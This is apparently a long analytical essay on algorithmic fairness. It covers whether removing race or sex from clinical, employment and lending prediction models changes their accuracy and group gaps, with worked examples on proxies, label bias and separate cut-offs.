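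Nineteen of the 24 concern equations that estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Many of the 19 report how diagnoses would change. In one national database, for example, the share of Black patients who qualified for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease more than doubled. This change matters, but it doesn't show whether the new diagnoses are correct. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) think many are not. Their review, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, on which Goel also worked, reports that estimates without race typically put Black patients' kidney function too low.

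Some of the other studies compared predictions with what later happened to patients:

- Lung function. Doctors have traditionally compared a patient's breathing with a normal range for the patient's race. In a study of later episodes of chronic lung disease, the AUC was 0.71 with race and 0.72 without it for one breathing measure, and 0.61 and 0.62 for another. The results for deaths were similar.
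- Donor kidneys. An index that predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail counts the donor's race. Two research teams found that removing race did not affect its accuracy, and that 50 to 70 more kidneys from Black donors might become available each year.
- Postpartum depression. Removing race made a model for women on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, more accurate. Retraining it on a more representative mix of patients helped more.

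Deaths and failed transplants are fairly reliable labels, so the lung and kidney results suggest that race contributed almost nothing. The depression result is stronger evidence for dropping race, but that model predicted diagnosis and treatment rather than depression itself. Women who get less care are less likely to be diagnosed, so a model that predicts diagnosis more accurately may not be better at identifying depression.

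Tipton and colleagues also describe race-blind scores that were inaccurate when checked against a reliable label, in this case death. Hospitals planned to ration intensive care in emergencies partly by an organ failure score that ignores race. In a study of 113,158 patients with respiratory failure or sepsis, Black patients died less often than white patients at almost every score. Among patients with the best scores, who would have had priority for treatment, 5.3% of Black patients and 6.9% of white patients died. The two death rates became about equal only after the researchers moved another 2,611 Black patients, 9.4% of those in the study, into this group. A hospital that used the score would have turned away Black patients who were more likely to survive than some of the white patients it treated.

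### A lung-screening model with two race terms

The most detailed test of removing race used a model that estimates how many days of life a smoker or former smoker would gain from three annual lung scans. An American medical society recommends scans for people who would gain at least 16.2 days. The model combines the person's risk of dying of lung cancer with their life expectancy, and it uses race to estimate both.

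For African Americans, the model's two parts have opposite effects on the estimated benefit of screening. Their predicted risk of dying of lung cancer is 48% higher than that of white people with similar smoking histories and illnesses, which makes screening more worthwhile. Their predicted risk of dying of any cause is also 22% higher, which reduces the benefit because someone saved from cancer then has fewer years left to live.

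The second adjustment is the controversial one. Coots and colleagues attribute the objection to *Considerations for using predictive models that include race as an input variable*, by Stevens, Caverly and colleagues. Black Americans live shorter lives partly because of income and where they live, so a model of life-years gained may be predicting social disadvantage instead of the benefit of a scan. Using it may deny people care because they have already been treated badly.

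In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) refitted both parts of the model without race and compared the predictions with deaths in a national survey. Two of the critics, Tanner Caverly and Kensaku Kawamoto, also co-wrote this paper.

When the model included race, it predicted 3% more lung cancer deaths among African Americans than occurred, and when race was removed, it predicted 28% fewer. For deaths from all causes, it predicted 3% too many with race and 10% too few without it. The predictions for white people hardly changed, since most of the data came from white people.

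The effect on who qualifies for screening depends heavily on which race term goes:

| Change to the model | African Americans eligible | Hispanic Americans eligible | Asian Americans eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove race from both parts | −39% | +108% | +73% |
| Remove race from life expectancy only | +13% | −14% | −26% |
| Use the person's own life expectancy or a similar white person's, whichever gives the larger benefit | +13% | no change | no change |

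Removing race completely would therefore have hurt the group the critics wanted to protect. About 414,000 African Americans would have lost eligibility. By the original model's estimate, they would have gained an average of 18.5 days each if they had stayed eligible. The newly eligible Hispanic and Asian Americans would have gained an average of fewer than 14 days each.

These estimates of days gained assume that the model with race is right. The comparison with actual deaths supports this for African Americans, but there is little evidence for other groups, because the survey data contained only 31 lung cancer deaths among Hispanic Americans and 4 among Asian Americans. Landy and colleagues also calculated the gain from screening rather than observing it, by applying a 20.4% reduction in lung cancer deaths from a large trial to everybody.

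Deaths are well recorded, and the race term in life expectancy made the predictions more accurate. This is therefore label bias only if the true outcome is defined, unusually, as how long people would live if society treated them equally. To estimate how much a scan will help a patient under present conditions, one should keep race in both parts. But someone who thinks it is unfair to count a shorter life expectancy against people when discrimination helped cause it can accept every number in the study and still object, so more data would not settle the disagreement.

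Landy and colleagues chose the compromise in the last row of the table. The model calculates an African American's life expectancy twice, once using their recorded race and once as if they were white, and uses whichever gives the larger benefit. The calculation of cancer risk still includes race. The people who become eligible would gain 15.5 days on average, just below the usual threshold, and nobody loses eligibility. The online version of the model now uses this method. When the researchers also set race to white in the cancer calculation, African Americans' estimated risk of cancer fell, so none of them became newly eligible.

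Coots and colleagues object that equalising screening rates can harm every group, since it means scanning some people for whom the drawbacks outweigh the benefits and missing others who need a scan. This is a fair argument against equal rates, but it doesn't apply very well to this compromise. Under the standard model, 25% of African Americans who have smoked are eligible, compared with only 6% of Hispanic Americans, and the compromise does nothing to close that gap. But it treats people with the same estimated benefit differently if one is African American and the other is white. According to *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups in Lung Cancer*, some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because a screening programme cannot both catch the same share of preventable harm in every group and treat people with the same estimated benefit alike.

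### The calculator for birth after a caesarean

The lung study also found that removing race hardly changed the overall AUC of either part of the model, even though the model now missed more than a quarter of African Americans' lung cancer deaths. An overall measure can hide a large error for a minority, which matters for a calculator used in obstetrics because the published comparison relies on overall accuracy.

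A woman who has had a caesarean can try for a vaginal birth next time or plan another caesarean. A vaginal birth usually means a faster recovery, less risk of infection and bleeding, and fewer problems in later pregnancies. A failed attempt can cause complications that a planned caesarean would have avoided. The obstetrician William Grobman and others developed the calculator, which estimates the chance that an attempt will succeed. The original version used age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, the reason for the previous caesarean, and race and ethnicity. It gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than otherwise similar white women.

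Coots and colleagues report that the calculator's lower scores for Black and Hispanic women match the records, in which these women succeed less often. They suspect that race stands in for things the calculator leaves out, such as income, education, access to care and unrecorded medical factors. Critics argued that the lower scores led doctors to advise women differently by race about whether to try.

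Grobman and others have since published a calculator without race. Coots and colleagues say that its overall accuracy is comparable to the old one's, but that its developers did not report accuracy or recommendation rates for each racial group. The new calculator may work equally well for everyone, or it may overestimate Black and Hispanic women's chances of a successful vaginal birth, in which case some of them will attempt one because their estimate was too high.

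Even with results for each group, the label would be a problem because doctors influence it. They decide during labour when to stop and operate. If they give up sooner on Black women, perhaps because a calculator predicted failure, the records will understate how often those women could have succeeded. A model trained on these records with a race term would then underestimate the chances of future Black patients. The data also have selective labels, since there is no outcome for a woman whose doctor talked her out of trying. By the twofold rule, the calculator without race is more accurate about women's real chances if doctors caused most of the recorded difference in success.

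## Why dropping the characteristic can narrow group gaps at little cost in recorded accuracy

When many people's predictions are close to a cut-off, such as the hiring firm's 60%, a small change in them changes many decisions. Höltgen and Oliver use this to explain how a blind model can have a much smaller selection-rate gap than an aware one and still be almost as accurate on the recorded labels.

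### A fixed offset has its largest effect in the middle

In a logistic regression, a characteristic such as sex shifts the total by the same amount for every member of a group, but the effect on a member's predicted probability depends on their other inputs. If two people match on every other input, and the model predicts 95% for the person in the first group and 90% for the person in the second, their odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1. Membership of the first group therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1. The same multiplier applies to everyone in that group, so when a person in the second group has a prediction of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the matching person in the first group has odds of 2.1 to 1, or 68%.

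A difference of 5 points near the top of the scale has become 18 points in the middle. With a cut-off of 50%, the model accepts everyone in the first group whose prediction lies between 50% and 68%, and rejects people in the second group who match them on everything else. Because the model has only one offset for the whole population, the offset that fits best overall can be too large for people near the cut-off, although the groups may in fact differ by that much there.

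Even accurate predictions can produce a selection-rate gap larger than the gap in the data. If every man has a 55% chance of success and every woman a 45% chance, the recorded success rates differ by 10 points, but a cut-off of 50% accepts all the men and none of the women. Höltgen and Oliver prove that a calibrated model's selection-rate gap is at least as large as the gap in the data if members of the disadvantaged group are more likely than members of the other group to receive each prediction below the cut-off, and less likely to receive each prediction above it. So it is a mistake to defend a model's decisions by pointing out that its predictions match the group averages.

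The paper illustrates the effect with census data from New York. The models use only education and sex to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One of the aware models uses boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees and doesn't have to apply a single offset to everyone.

| Model | Education men need | Education women need | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
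|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | Associate's degree | Master's degree | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Aware boosted trees | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Blind logistic regression | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

Dropping sex from the logistic regression turns a 26.5-point gap in men's favour into a 6-point gap in women's favour, because more of the women have degrees. Accuracy falls by 0.1 points.

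This near-tie arises partly because the aware logistic regression overestimates men's incomes around the cut-off. The aware boosted trees differ from it only in requiring men to have a bachelor's degree, which raises accuracy by 0.3 points. The blind logistic regression also requires this of men, but it accepts women with a bachelor's degree too, which lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. The loss from dropping sex is therefore still small when measured against the boosted trees, but it is four times the loss measured against the aware logistic regression.

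### Why so little accuracy is lost

Women whose highest degree is a bachelor's are about 24% of all women in the New York data, or roughly 12% of everybody. If accepting them all lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, about 48% of them must earn $50,000 or more. Rejecting one of these women is right 52% of the time and accepting her 48%, so accuracy hardly depends on which the model does. Overall, the two logistic regressions give different predictions for roughly 16% of people but have about the same accuracy.

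Models with nearly the same accuracy can make different decisions about many individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that many predictions therefore depend on which model the developer happened to choose, as well as on the data.

Höltgen and Oliver work out how far two such models can differ. Starting from the most accurate possible decisions, the way to change the most decisions for a given loss of accuracy is to first reverse those about people whose recorded success rates are closest to 50%. If everyone's rate is at least c away from 50%, a loss of ε allows at most ε/(2c) of the decisions to change. If c is 5 points, a 1-point loss of accuracy allows up to 10% of decisions to change. The selection-rate gap can then change by at most 10% divided by the smaller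 group's share of the population, which is 20 points if the groups are equal in size.

Multiplicity has some practical importance under American discrimination law. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, but the defence can fail if an alternative would serve that purpose equally well with a smaller gap. Höltgen and Oliver suggest that a blind model may be such an alternative. A blind model is also easy to find, since the developer only has to delete a column. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) takes the more ambitious approach of sampling from the whole set of equally accurate models and identifying the fairest.

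### A bound for logistic regression

For logistic regression, Höltgen and Oliver also calculate how much the gap must be able to shrink. They take a finished aware model and set the weight for sex to zero without retraining. Let c_G be the original weight for women, which is negative, and let σ be the function that converts a total into a probability. The change affects only the women whose aware predictions lie between σ(c_G) and 0.5, because these are the women whom the model rejects with the penalty and accepts without it. If Q is this set of women, then

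new gap = old gap − P(Q)/P(women)

provided that women are still the less selected group afterwards. In the national income data, the weight for women is −0.86, so Q contains women with predictions between 30% and 50%. They make up 6.9% of everybody, and women as a whole make up 48%, so the gap narrows by about 14 points. Höltgen and Oliver describe this as a 64% reduction, which implies that the gap was originally about 23 points. A footnote in the paper puts the original gap at 5.2 points, but this cannot be right, because the gap would then have narrowed by more than its own size.

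Their figure for the loss of accuracy also needs correcting. They say that accuracy would change by at most 0.7 points, but their printed formula, 2σ(−c_G)·P(Q), gives 9.7. If the aware predictions are calibrated for these women, at least 30% of them have high incomes and at most 70% do not. Accepting them then lowers accuracy by at most 40 points within the set, or 2.8 points overall. The bound therefore guarantees a large reduction in the gap but doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is small. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

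### Results on census and unemployment records

Höltgen and Oliver trained aware and blind versions of logistic regression and boosted trees on three datasets. Two come from the American census. The income data cover about 1.7 million people, and the employment data, used to predict whether someone has a job, cover about 3.2 million. The third dataset covers 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland and is used to predict whether each will be employed for at least six of the next 24 months. The researchers dropped one characteristic at a time, either sex or race in the American data and either gender or citizenship in the Swiss data.

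No blind model lost as much as 1% of its accuracy in any comparison, and some became slightly more accurate. The selection-rate gaps shrank by roughly 15% to 80%. The American samples are so large that chance is unlikely to explain those results.

Using boosted trees instead of logistic regression raised the accuracy of the aware income model from 77.4% to 82.1%. A developer who chooses logistic regression because it is simple has already given up far more accuracy than they would lose by dropping sex.

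Dropping sex from the logistic regression produced the largest reduction in the income data, about 80%. If the aware model's gap was about 23 points, the blind model's was about 5. The gap in the records is 15 points, so the aware model exaggerated the recorded difference between men and women and the blind model understated it. This fits the offset explanation. But boosted trees, which have no fixed offset, had the largest reduction in the employment data, also about 80%, so the offset can't be the whole explanation. In the same data, logistic regression selected women more often than men. The percentages ignore the direction of the gap, so they can understate how far it moved.

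Dropping race had a smaller effect, reducing the gap between white and Black people by around 20% with almost no overall loss of accuracy. But Black people make up only a tenth of that sample, so the overall figures could hide a much larger loss of accuracy for them, as in the lung-screening study.

### Job training for the unemployed

The Austrian employment service developed a model to sort jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. It planned to offer expensive training only to people at medium risk, reasoning that those at low risk would find work anyway and those at high risk would benefit too little. The published version of the model gave women a weight of −0.14 and applied a further penalty only to women with care obligations. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group. Defenders said the predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Because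 of the controversy, the service repeatedly delayed the system and had not put it into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

The weight of −0.14 is small by itself. The high-risk group consists of people with less than a 25% chance of finding enough work. If a man's chance is exactly 25%, an otherwise identical woman's is 22.5%, so the weight alone would exclude only women in a narrow range near the cutoff. The care penalty widens that range for women with care obligations.

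Höltgen and Oliver could not get the Austrian data, so they imitated the system with the Swiss records. Boosted trees that used gender put 3.9% of men and 8.3% of women in the high-risk group. Without gender, the shares were 4.5% and 6.1%, and the AUC fell from 0.700 to 0.697. With logistic regression, dropping gender narrowed the gap from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points, and the AUC stayed at 0.680.

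The blind model would therefore have refused training to fewer women and slightly more men, and it would have predicted employment about as well. Höltgen and Oliver conclude that it could make the policy fairer and equally efficient. The claim about fairness has stronger support than the claim about efficiency, because the programme is efficient if it trains the people who benefit most, and neither model predicts who they are. The researchers point out that a person's risk of unemployment may be a poor guide to how much a course would help, and that the assumption that people at medium risk gain most is unproven. If that assumption is wrong, the women whom the aware model excluded might have been the best candidates for training.

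### Four public programmes with mixed results

An older set of tests was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) built models for programmes that help a fixed number of people, schools or buildings. They trained each model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. They measured fairness as equal opportunity among those who turned out to need help. The original models found 30% to 100% more of the cases in one group than in the other.

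Dropping the characteristic had a different result in almost every setting:

- In Johnson County, Kansas, the model chose 500 people with a history of mental health needs who were at risk of going to jail. Removing race made it somewhat less fair on average.
- In San Jose, California, the model chose 500 apartment buildings and similar properties for safety inspections. Removing median income changed neither fairness nor accuracy.
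- In El Salvador, the model chose 10,000 pupils at risk of leaving school. Removing their age relative to their grade made the model somewhat fairer but moderately less accurate.
- On DonorsChoose, an American site where teachers raise money for classroom projects, the model chose 1,000 projects at risk of missing their target. Removing the poverty level made it somewhat fairer.

The gap did not disappear in either of the last two. Lamba and colleagues conclude that dropping the characteristic does not reliably make a model fairer.

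Höltgen and Oliver measured gaps in who is selected, while Lamba and colleagues measured gaps in who is overlooked among those in need, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The Kansas and San Jose models also had far more inputs (3,465 and 1,657) than the blind Swiss models, which had 28, or the census models, which had fewer. With so many inputs, a model can often reconstruct much of the missing column, which may be why removing income had no effect in San Jose. But the Kansas test is the only one of the four that concerns race, and the only one in which omission made things worse. An agency with hundreds or thousands of inputs shouldn't expect the reductions that Höltgen and Oliver found.

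Lamba and colleagues also tried to exploit multiplicity by choosing the fairest of the many models they had trained. This generally reduced accuracy a lot. On DonorsChoose, removing the gap this way cut the model's precision, the share of chosen projects that really needed help, by nearly half. Even if a fair and accurate model exists, an ordinary search may not find it.

### What the recorded labels leave open

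Both teams measured accuracy against the recorded labels. A small loss in this accuracy means that the model predicts those labels nearly as well without the characteristic, but it doesn't show that the predictions are closer to the truth.

In the New York example, about 48% of women with only a bachelor's degree earned $50,000 or more, so accepting them all reduced recorded accuracy by 0.4 points. If the aim is to predict income, the records are probably about right and the loss is real. But suppose a firm treats high pay as evidence of good work, and 55% of these women do work that would earn $50,000 if employers paid men and women equally. Accepting them all would then raise true accuracy by about 1.2 points, though the recorded results would be the same. Favier and Calders (2025) argue more generally in *From Implicit to Explicit Assumptions* that it may be difficult to choose the correct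 model without stating what kind of bias the data contain.

Höltgen and Oliver doubt that models of social outcomes estimate "true" probabilities, and they assume that a smaller selection-rate gap is often desirable if accuracy barely falls. Someone who accepts this has a reason to prefer the blind model without knowing whether the labels are biased. Someone who thinks the recorded gap fairly reflects real differences may see no benefit in narrowing it, and might object that the blind model favours women in the New York data. Höltgen and Oliver advise developers to compare aware and blind models, and say that dropping a characteristic is not enough to make decisions fair.

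### Aware models with a separate cut-off for each group

An aware model designed to narrow a gap can match a blind model's gap with at least equal recorded accuracy, as Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* Suppose a blind model accepts 40% of men and 35% of women. An aware model can use a different cut-off for each sex to accept the same shares, choosing the people within each sex who have the highest chances of a positive recorded outcome. No other way of accepting those shares is more accurate, so the blind model can at best equal it. The proof assumes that the aware model has everyone's exact chances.

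In the New York data, an aware rule could accept men with at least a bachelor's degree, women with at least a master's, and three quarters of the women with only a bachelor's. It would select 38.9% of each sex and be correct about 70.0% of the time. The aware logistic regression was equally accurate but had a gap of 26.5 points, and the blind one was slightly less accurate. Choosing at random among the women with only a bachelor's would be hard to defend, but a model with more inputs could choose the strongest.

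Separate cut-offs have worked well in practice. Using an older set of American income records, Lipton and colleagues raised women's selection rate from 31% to 53% of men's without reducing the model's 85% accuracy. When Lamba and colleagues tried separate cut-offs in their four programmes, the gaps shrank every time and in most cases disappeared, with negligible loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared more than 11,000 models and found that the best trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates always came from training the most accurate model and adjusting its decisions afterwards. Höltgen and Oliver left such adjustments out of their comparison to show how much a basic choice of inputs matters.

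The advantage can extend to true accuracy, depending on the form of the bias. If supervisors mark every woman down by the same amount, the aware model still ranks women correctly against each other, and a lower cut-off for women corrects for the unfair ratings. If supervisors are unfair only to some women, such as those who have taken a career break, the ranking among women is also wrong, and a separate cut-off cannot correct it.

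A developer could instead try to close the remaining gap by removing every trace of the group from the information the model uses. This goes much further than deleting a column, and it can make the model's predictions worse. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) did this with a well-known income dataset and cut the selection-rate gap from 40 points to 4. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the gap in error rates rose from 28 points to 40.

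Parikh and colleagues also cite a theorem about models that select the same share of two groups. Such a model's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' recorded success rates. For men and women in the national income data, that difference is 15 percentage points, so a perfect model would have to become much less accurate to select both at the same rate. Models that are right about 80% of the time already have error rates that add up to roughly 40 points, so the theorem does not require them to lose any accuracy.

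Using separate cut-offs means treating people differently by group, and Lipton and colleagues note that whether this is legal is debated. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. A firm covered by that rule may therefore be unable to use the more accurate method, even if it is only trying to correct for supervisors who underrate women.

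## How the characteristic returns through other features and through the people who use the score

A firm that is not allowed to use separate cut-offs for each group can still delete the protected characteristic from the data and retrain the model. The effect depends on the remaining inputs, because training gives extra weight to any input that helps predict the missing characteristic. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and an exact formula gives the extra weight in linear models.

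### How a proxy takes over the missing weight

Suppose the only other input is the neighbourhood where a person lives. Let N be 1 for the north of a town and 0 for the south. As before, A is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and Y′ is the recorded label. The aware model is

Y′ = k + wN + cA + e

Here k is a constant, w is the neighbourhood's own effect on the records, and c is the recorded difference between the groups within a neighbourhood. The remainder, e, is uncorrelated with both inputs. To find out what happens when A is missing, predict A from the neighbourhood:

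A = h + dN + u

The number h is the first group's share of people in the south, and d is how much larger its share is in the north. The remainder, u, is the part of group membership that the neighbourhood does not predict. Substituting this into the aware model gives

Y′ = (k + ch) + (w + cd)N + (cu + e)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with N, so the best-fitting blind model gives the neighbourhood a weight of w + cd. This is the neighbourhood's own effect plus the group effect times how well the neighbourhood predicts the group. (Logistic regression behaves similarly, but the formula is then only approximate.)

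In the earlier two-group example, 60% of each group would do the job well, but supervisors record success for 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Suppose 80% of the first group lives in the north, 80% of the second lives in the south, and neighbourhood has no effect on anyone's work. Then w is 0, c is 0.20 and d is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the blind model gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.12. It predicts 0.56 for people in the north and 0.44 for people in the south.

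The average prediction is 0.536 for the first group and 0.464 for the second. This gap of 7.2 points is 36%, or 0.60 squared, of the recorded gap of 20 points. The factor of 0.60 applies twice. Each neighbourhood contains both groups, so the model learns a difference of 12 points between neighbourhoods instead of 20. Each group also lives in both neighbourhoods, which reduces the gap between the groups' average predictions from 12 points to 7.2.

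The predictions are 4 points too low in the north and 16 points too low in the south, so the mean squared error against the true rates is 0.0136. This is between the 0.01 for a blind model with no proxy and the 0.02 for the aware model.

| Share of people whose neighbourhood matches their group | Prediction in the north | Prediction in the south | Share of the recorded gap that survives | True error |
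|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.0100 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 36% | 0.0136 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.0164 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.0200 |

If the neighbourhood reveals the group perfectly, dropping the characteristic changes nothing.

Several weak proxies together can preserve nearly as much of the gap between groups as one strong proxy. Suppose the files contain five features that each match a person's group 80% of the time and vary independently within each group. A blind model that fits the records perfectly then keeps 53% of the gap if it has two of these features, and 81% if it has all five. This may be why deleting a column had so little effect in some of the public programmes with thousands of inputs.

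A cut-off can also make the remaining gap much larger than the average predictions suggest. If the firm accepts everyone above 0.50, it accepts everyone in the north, including 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The selection-rate gap is 60 points, compared with 100 for the aware model. The harm also falls on different people. Members of the second group who live in the north are now accepted, while members of the first group who live in the south are rejected, although the aware model had rated them correctly.

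Proxies make the choice between keeping and dropping the characteristic matter less, but they don't reverse the twofold rule from the earlier section, under which dropping it helps if the recorded difference is more than twice the true one. The difference between the two models' errors is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the first group's share of people with the same inputs. This averages 0.25 without the neighbourhood and 0.16 with it, so including the neighbourhood means that dropping the characteristic lowers the error by 0.0064 instead of 0.01. When dropping it raises the error, proxies make the increase smaller in the same way. Critics are right that a blind model still uses proxies, but this alone is no reason to prefer the aware model.

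### Strong and weak proxies in real data

An experiment by Ceccon and colleagues shows how much proxies matter when the labels are biased. The researchers switched some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, and trained models on the data without giving them the protected characteristic.

To measure the proxies, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the characteristic from the other inputs and calculated its AUC. The table gives this AUC alongside the equal-opportunity gaps, in percentage points, on unaltered test data.

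| Data and characteristic | Strength of proxies (AUC) | Gap with no labels switched | Gap with 20% switched | Gap with all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Older income data, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime in communities, race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Older income data, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin tone | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
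| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Rearrest, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Census employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The four settings with the strongest proxies ended with the largest gaps. In the two settings with the weakest proxies, even switching every favourable label in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable made no statistically reliable difference to the gap.

The switched labels still did harm in the census employment data, where the model became worse at identifying employed people in both groups. The same thing happens in the two-group example without a neighbourhood, where the blind model underrates everyone by 10 points. When the proxies are weak, the bias spreads across the whole population, so the predictions get worse but the gap between the groups stays small.

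Deleting a column can remove very little of the information a model has about a characteristic. The model could tell men from women almost perfectly from the chest X-rays, which have no sex column.

The eight settings also differ in other ways. For example, the disadvantaged group makes up about 11% of the census employment data and 46% of the X-ray data, and switching labels in a smaller group changes fewer records. Weakening the proxies within one dataset is a better test. Ceccon and colleagues did this by repeatedly removing the input most correlated with the characteristic and retraining the model. As the proxies weakened, switching labels widened the gap less. The effect was clearer for sex in the older income data than for race in the employment data, where the proxies were weak from the start.

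The researchers also tried removing a single input from data with no switched labels. Removing the input most correlated with marital status greatly narrowed both the selection-rate gap and the equal-opportunity gap in the older income data, but hardly changed either gap in the employment data. A developer can therefore check how well the inputs predict the group to get a rough idea of whether removing proxies will narrow a gap.

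In six of the eight settings with 20% of labels switched, leaving the whole disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving people out. But it suggests that adding records from a group can do little good if those records are biased.

The original records may also be biased. The experiment isolates the effect of the bias the researchers added, but doesn't show how close any model came to the true outcome.

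### Lending without gender

American lenders must leave race and gender out of their models. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that these models can still inadvertently favour some groups. In one study of lending, leaving gender out widened a gap.

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from the consumer lender Home Credit to train models under simulated versions of different countries' laws. Singapore lets lenders collect gender and use it in their models, the European Union lets them collect it but not use it to decide individual applications, and the United States forbids both for this type of loan.

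INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, by one of the researchers, reports that when the model left out gender, discrimination was nearly 2.8 times as large and profit was about 0.25% lower. Discrimination here means the difference between men's and women's positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who turn out to be good borrowers. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has probably rejected some women who were safer than men it accepted. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* adds that in one simulation, using gender lowered women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

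This seems to contradict Höltgen and Oliver's results, in which blind models had smaller gaps. But women in the lending data repaid more reliably than men with similar files, so the aware model raised their scores, and dropping gender removed that increase. In the census data, dropping gender removed an adjustment against women.

Suppose that 95% of women and 90% of men with three years of work experience repay their loans, and that four in five applicants with that experience are men. A model that isn't given the applicants' sex will predict a 91% chance of repayment for all of them. A lender that requires 93% will then reject them all, including the women, whose repayment rate meets its standard.

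If the women's better record is genuine, the recorded difference equals the true one, and the twofold rule favours keeping gender. But repayment records are selective labels, so the better record could instead reflect bias reversal if past loan officers demanded stronger applications from women. The ratio of 2.8 also doesn't show how large the original gap was, and it could have been small.

The researchers then deliberately reintroduced gender by predicting it. A lender that operates in several countries could train a model to predict gender where the law allows it to collect that information, and use the predictions elsewhere. The predictions were up to 91% accurate. According to INSEAD Knowledge, using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

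This result seems odd at first because predicted gender adds no information to the other inputs. If the blind model had made full use of those inputs, adding predicted gender should have changed nothing. Kelley and colleagues attribute the discrimination in their traditional statistical models to omitted-variable bias, and in their machine-learning models to changes in how the software creates and selects features when gender is missing. An input that is useful mainly in combination with gender appears useless without it, so the software may discard that input. A proxy can restore the characteristic only if the trained model uses it, and the blind model seems to have left much of the inputs' information about gender unused.

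### Removing the proxies as well

A firm that suspects its neighbourhood column is standing in for the protected characteristic could delete that column too. This would be right in the two-group example, where neighbourhood has no effect of its own, so removing it lowers the true error from 0.0136 to 0.01.

But suppose 70% of people in the north really do succeed at the job, compared with 50% in the south, whichever group they belong to, perhaps because northerners live closer to it. Supervisors still under-record the second group's success by 20 points. The neighbourhood's weight in the blind model is now 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32, and the model predicts 0.66 for the north and 0.34 for the south. These predictions are off by the same 4 and 16 points as before, so the error is still 0.0136. If the firm removes the neighbourhood as well, the model predicts 0.50 for everybody, and the error rises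 to 0.02.

The twofold rule therefore applies to the proxy too. If the groups don't truly differ within a neighbourhood, removing neighbourhood from the model helps when the weight it gained by standing in for the group, here 12 points, is larger than its own true effect. The best solution in this example is to keep neighbourhood at its own weight of 0.20, but the firm needs the group column during training to separate that weight from the 12 points.

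Lenders tend to review their inputs one at a time and remove those that look too closely related to a protected characteristic. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for deciding which inputs are too closely related, and a way to adjust an input instead of removing it. The test checks whether any value of a feature, or range of values, reveals who belongs to the protected group. It divides a numerical feature into ranges, such as ten that each hold a tenth of the population, and finds the one with the largest share of group members. If that share is at or above a threshold, the feature counts as a proxy.

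A fixed threshold would be much harder to reach for small groups, so the threshold depends on the group's size. Let π be the group's share of the population and B the required strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the value is among members than among everyone else. The threshold is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

When B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require evidence of about 614 to 1 for the smallest group.

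Common measures of average association can miss such values. In Sharma's simulation, 91% of people in one range of a feature's values belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. The feature's AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, because its other values revealed almost nothing about group membership. In census data, another average measure rated birth in the United States as more informative about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander than birth in China, India or Vietnam. The new test correctly picked out the three Asian countries.

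Once the test has found a proxy, a second model learns a correction to add to it, calculated from the person's other inputs. The model is trained to lower the largest share of group members in any range while keeping the corrections small. Training requires data on people's groups, but using the model afterwards does not.

Sharma tried this on Californian census data from 2018, using education to help predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. People the census classes as "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high school diploma. This was just enough to count as a proxy with B set to 3, a far weaker standard than 19. Removing education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment reduced the largest share from 29% to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that education had contributed. Adding random noise to education worked much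 worse, because once the noise had reduced the share to about 20%, education no longer improved the predictions.

The loss from removing education was small because the other inputs also predict income. It could be larger for a feature with no close substitute.

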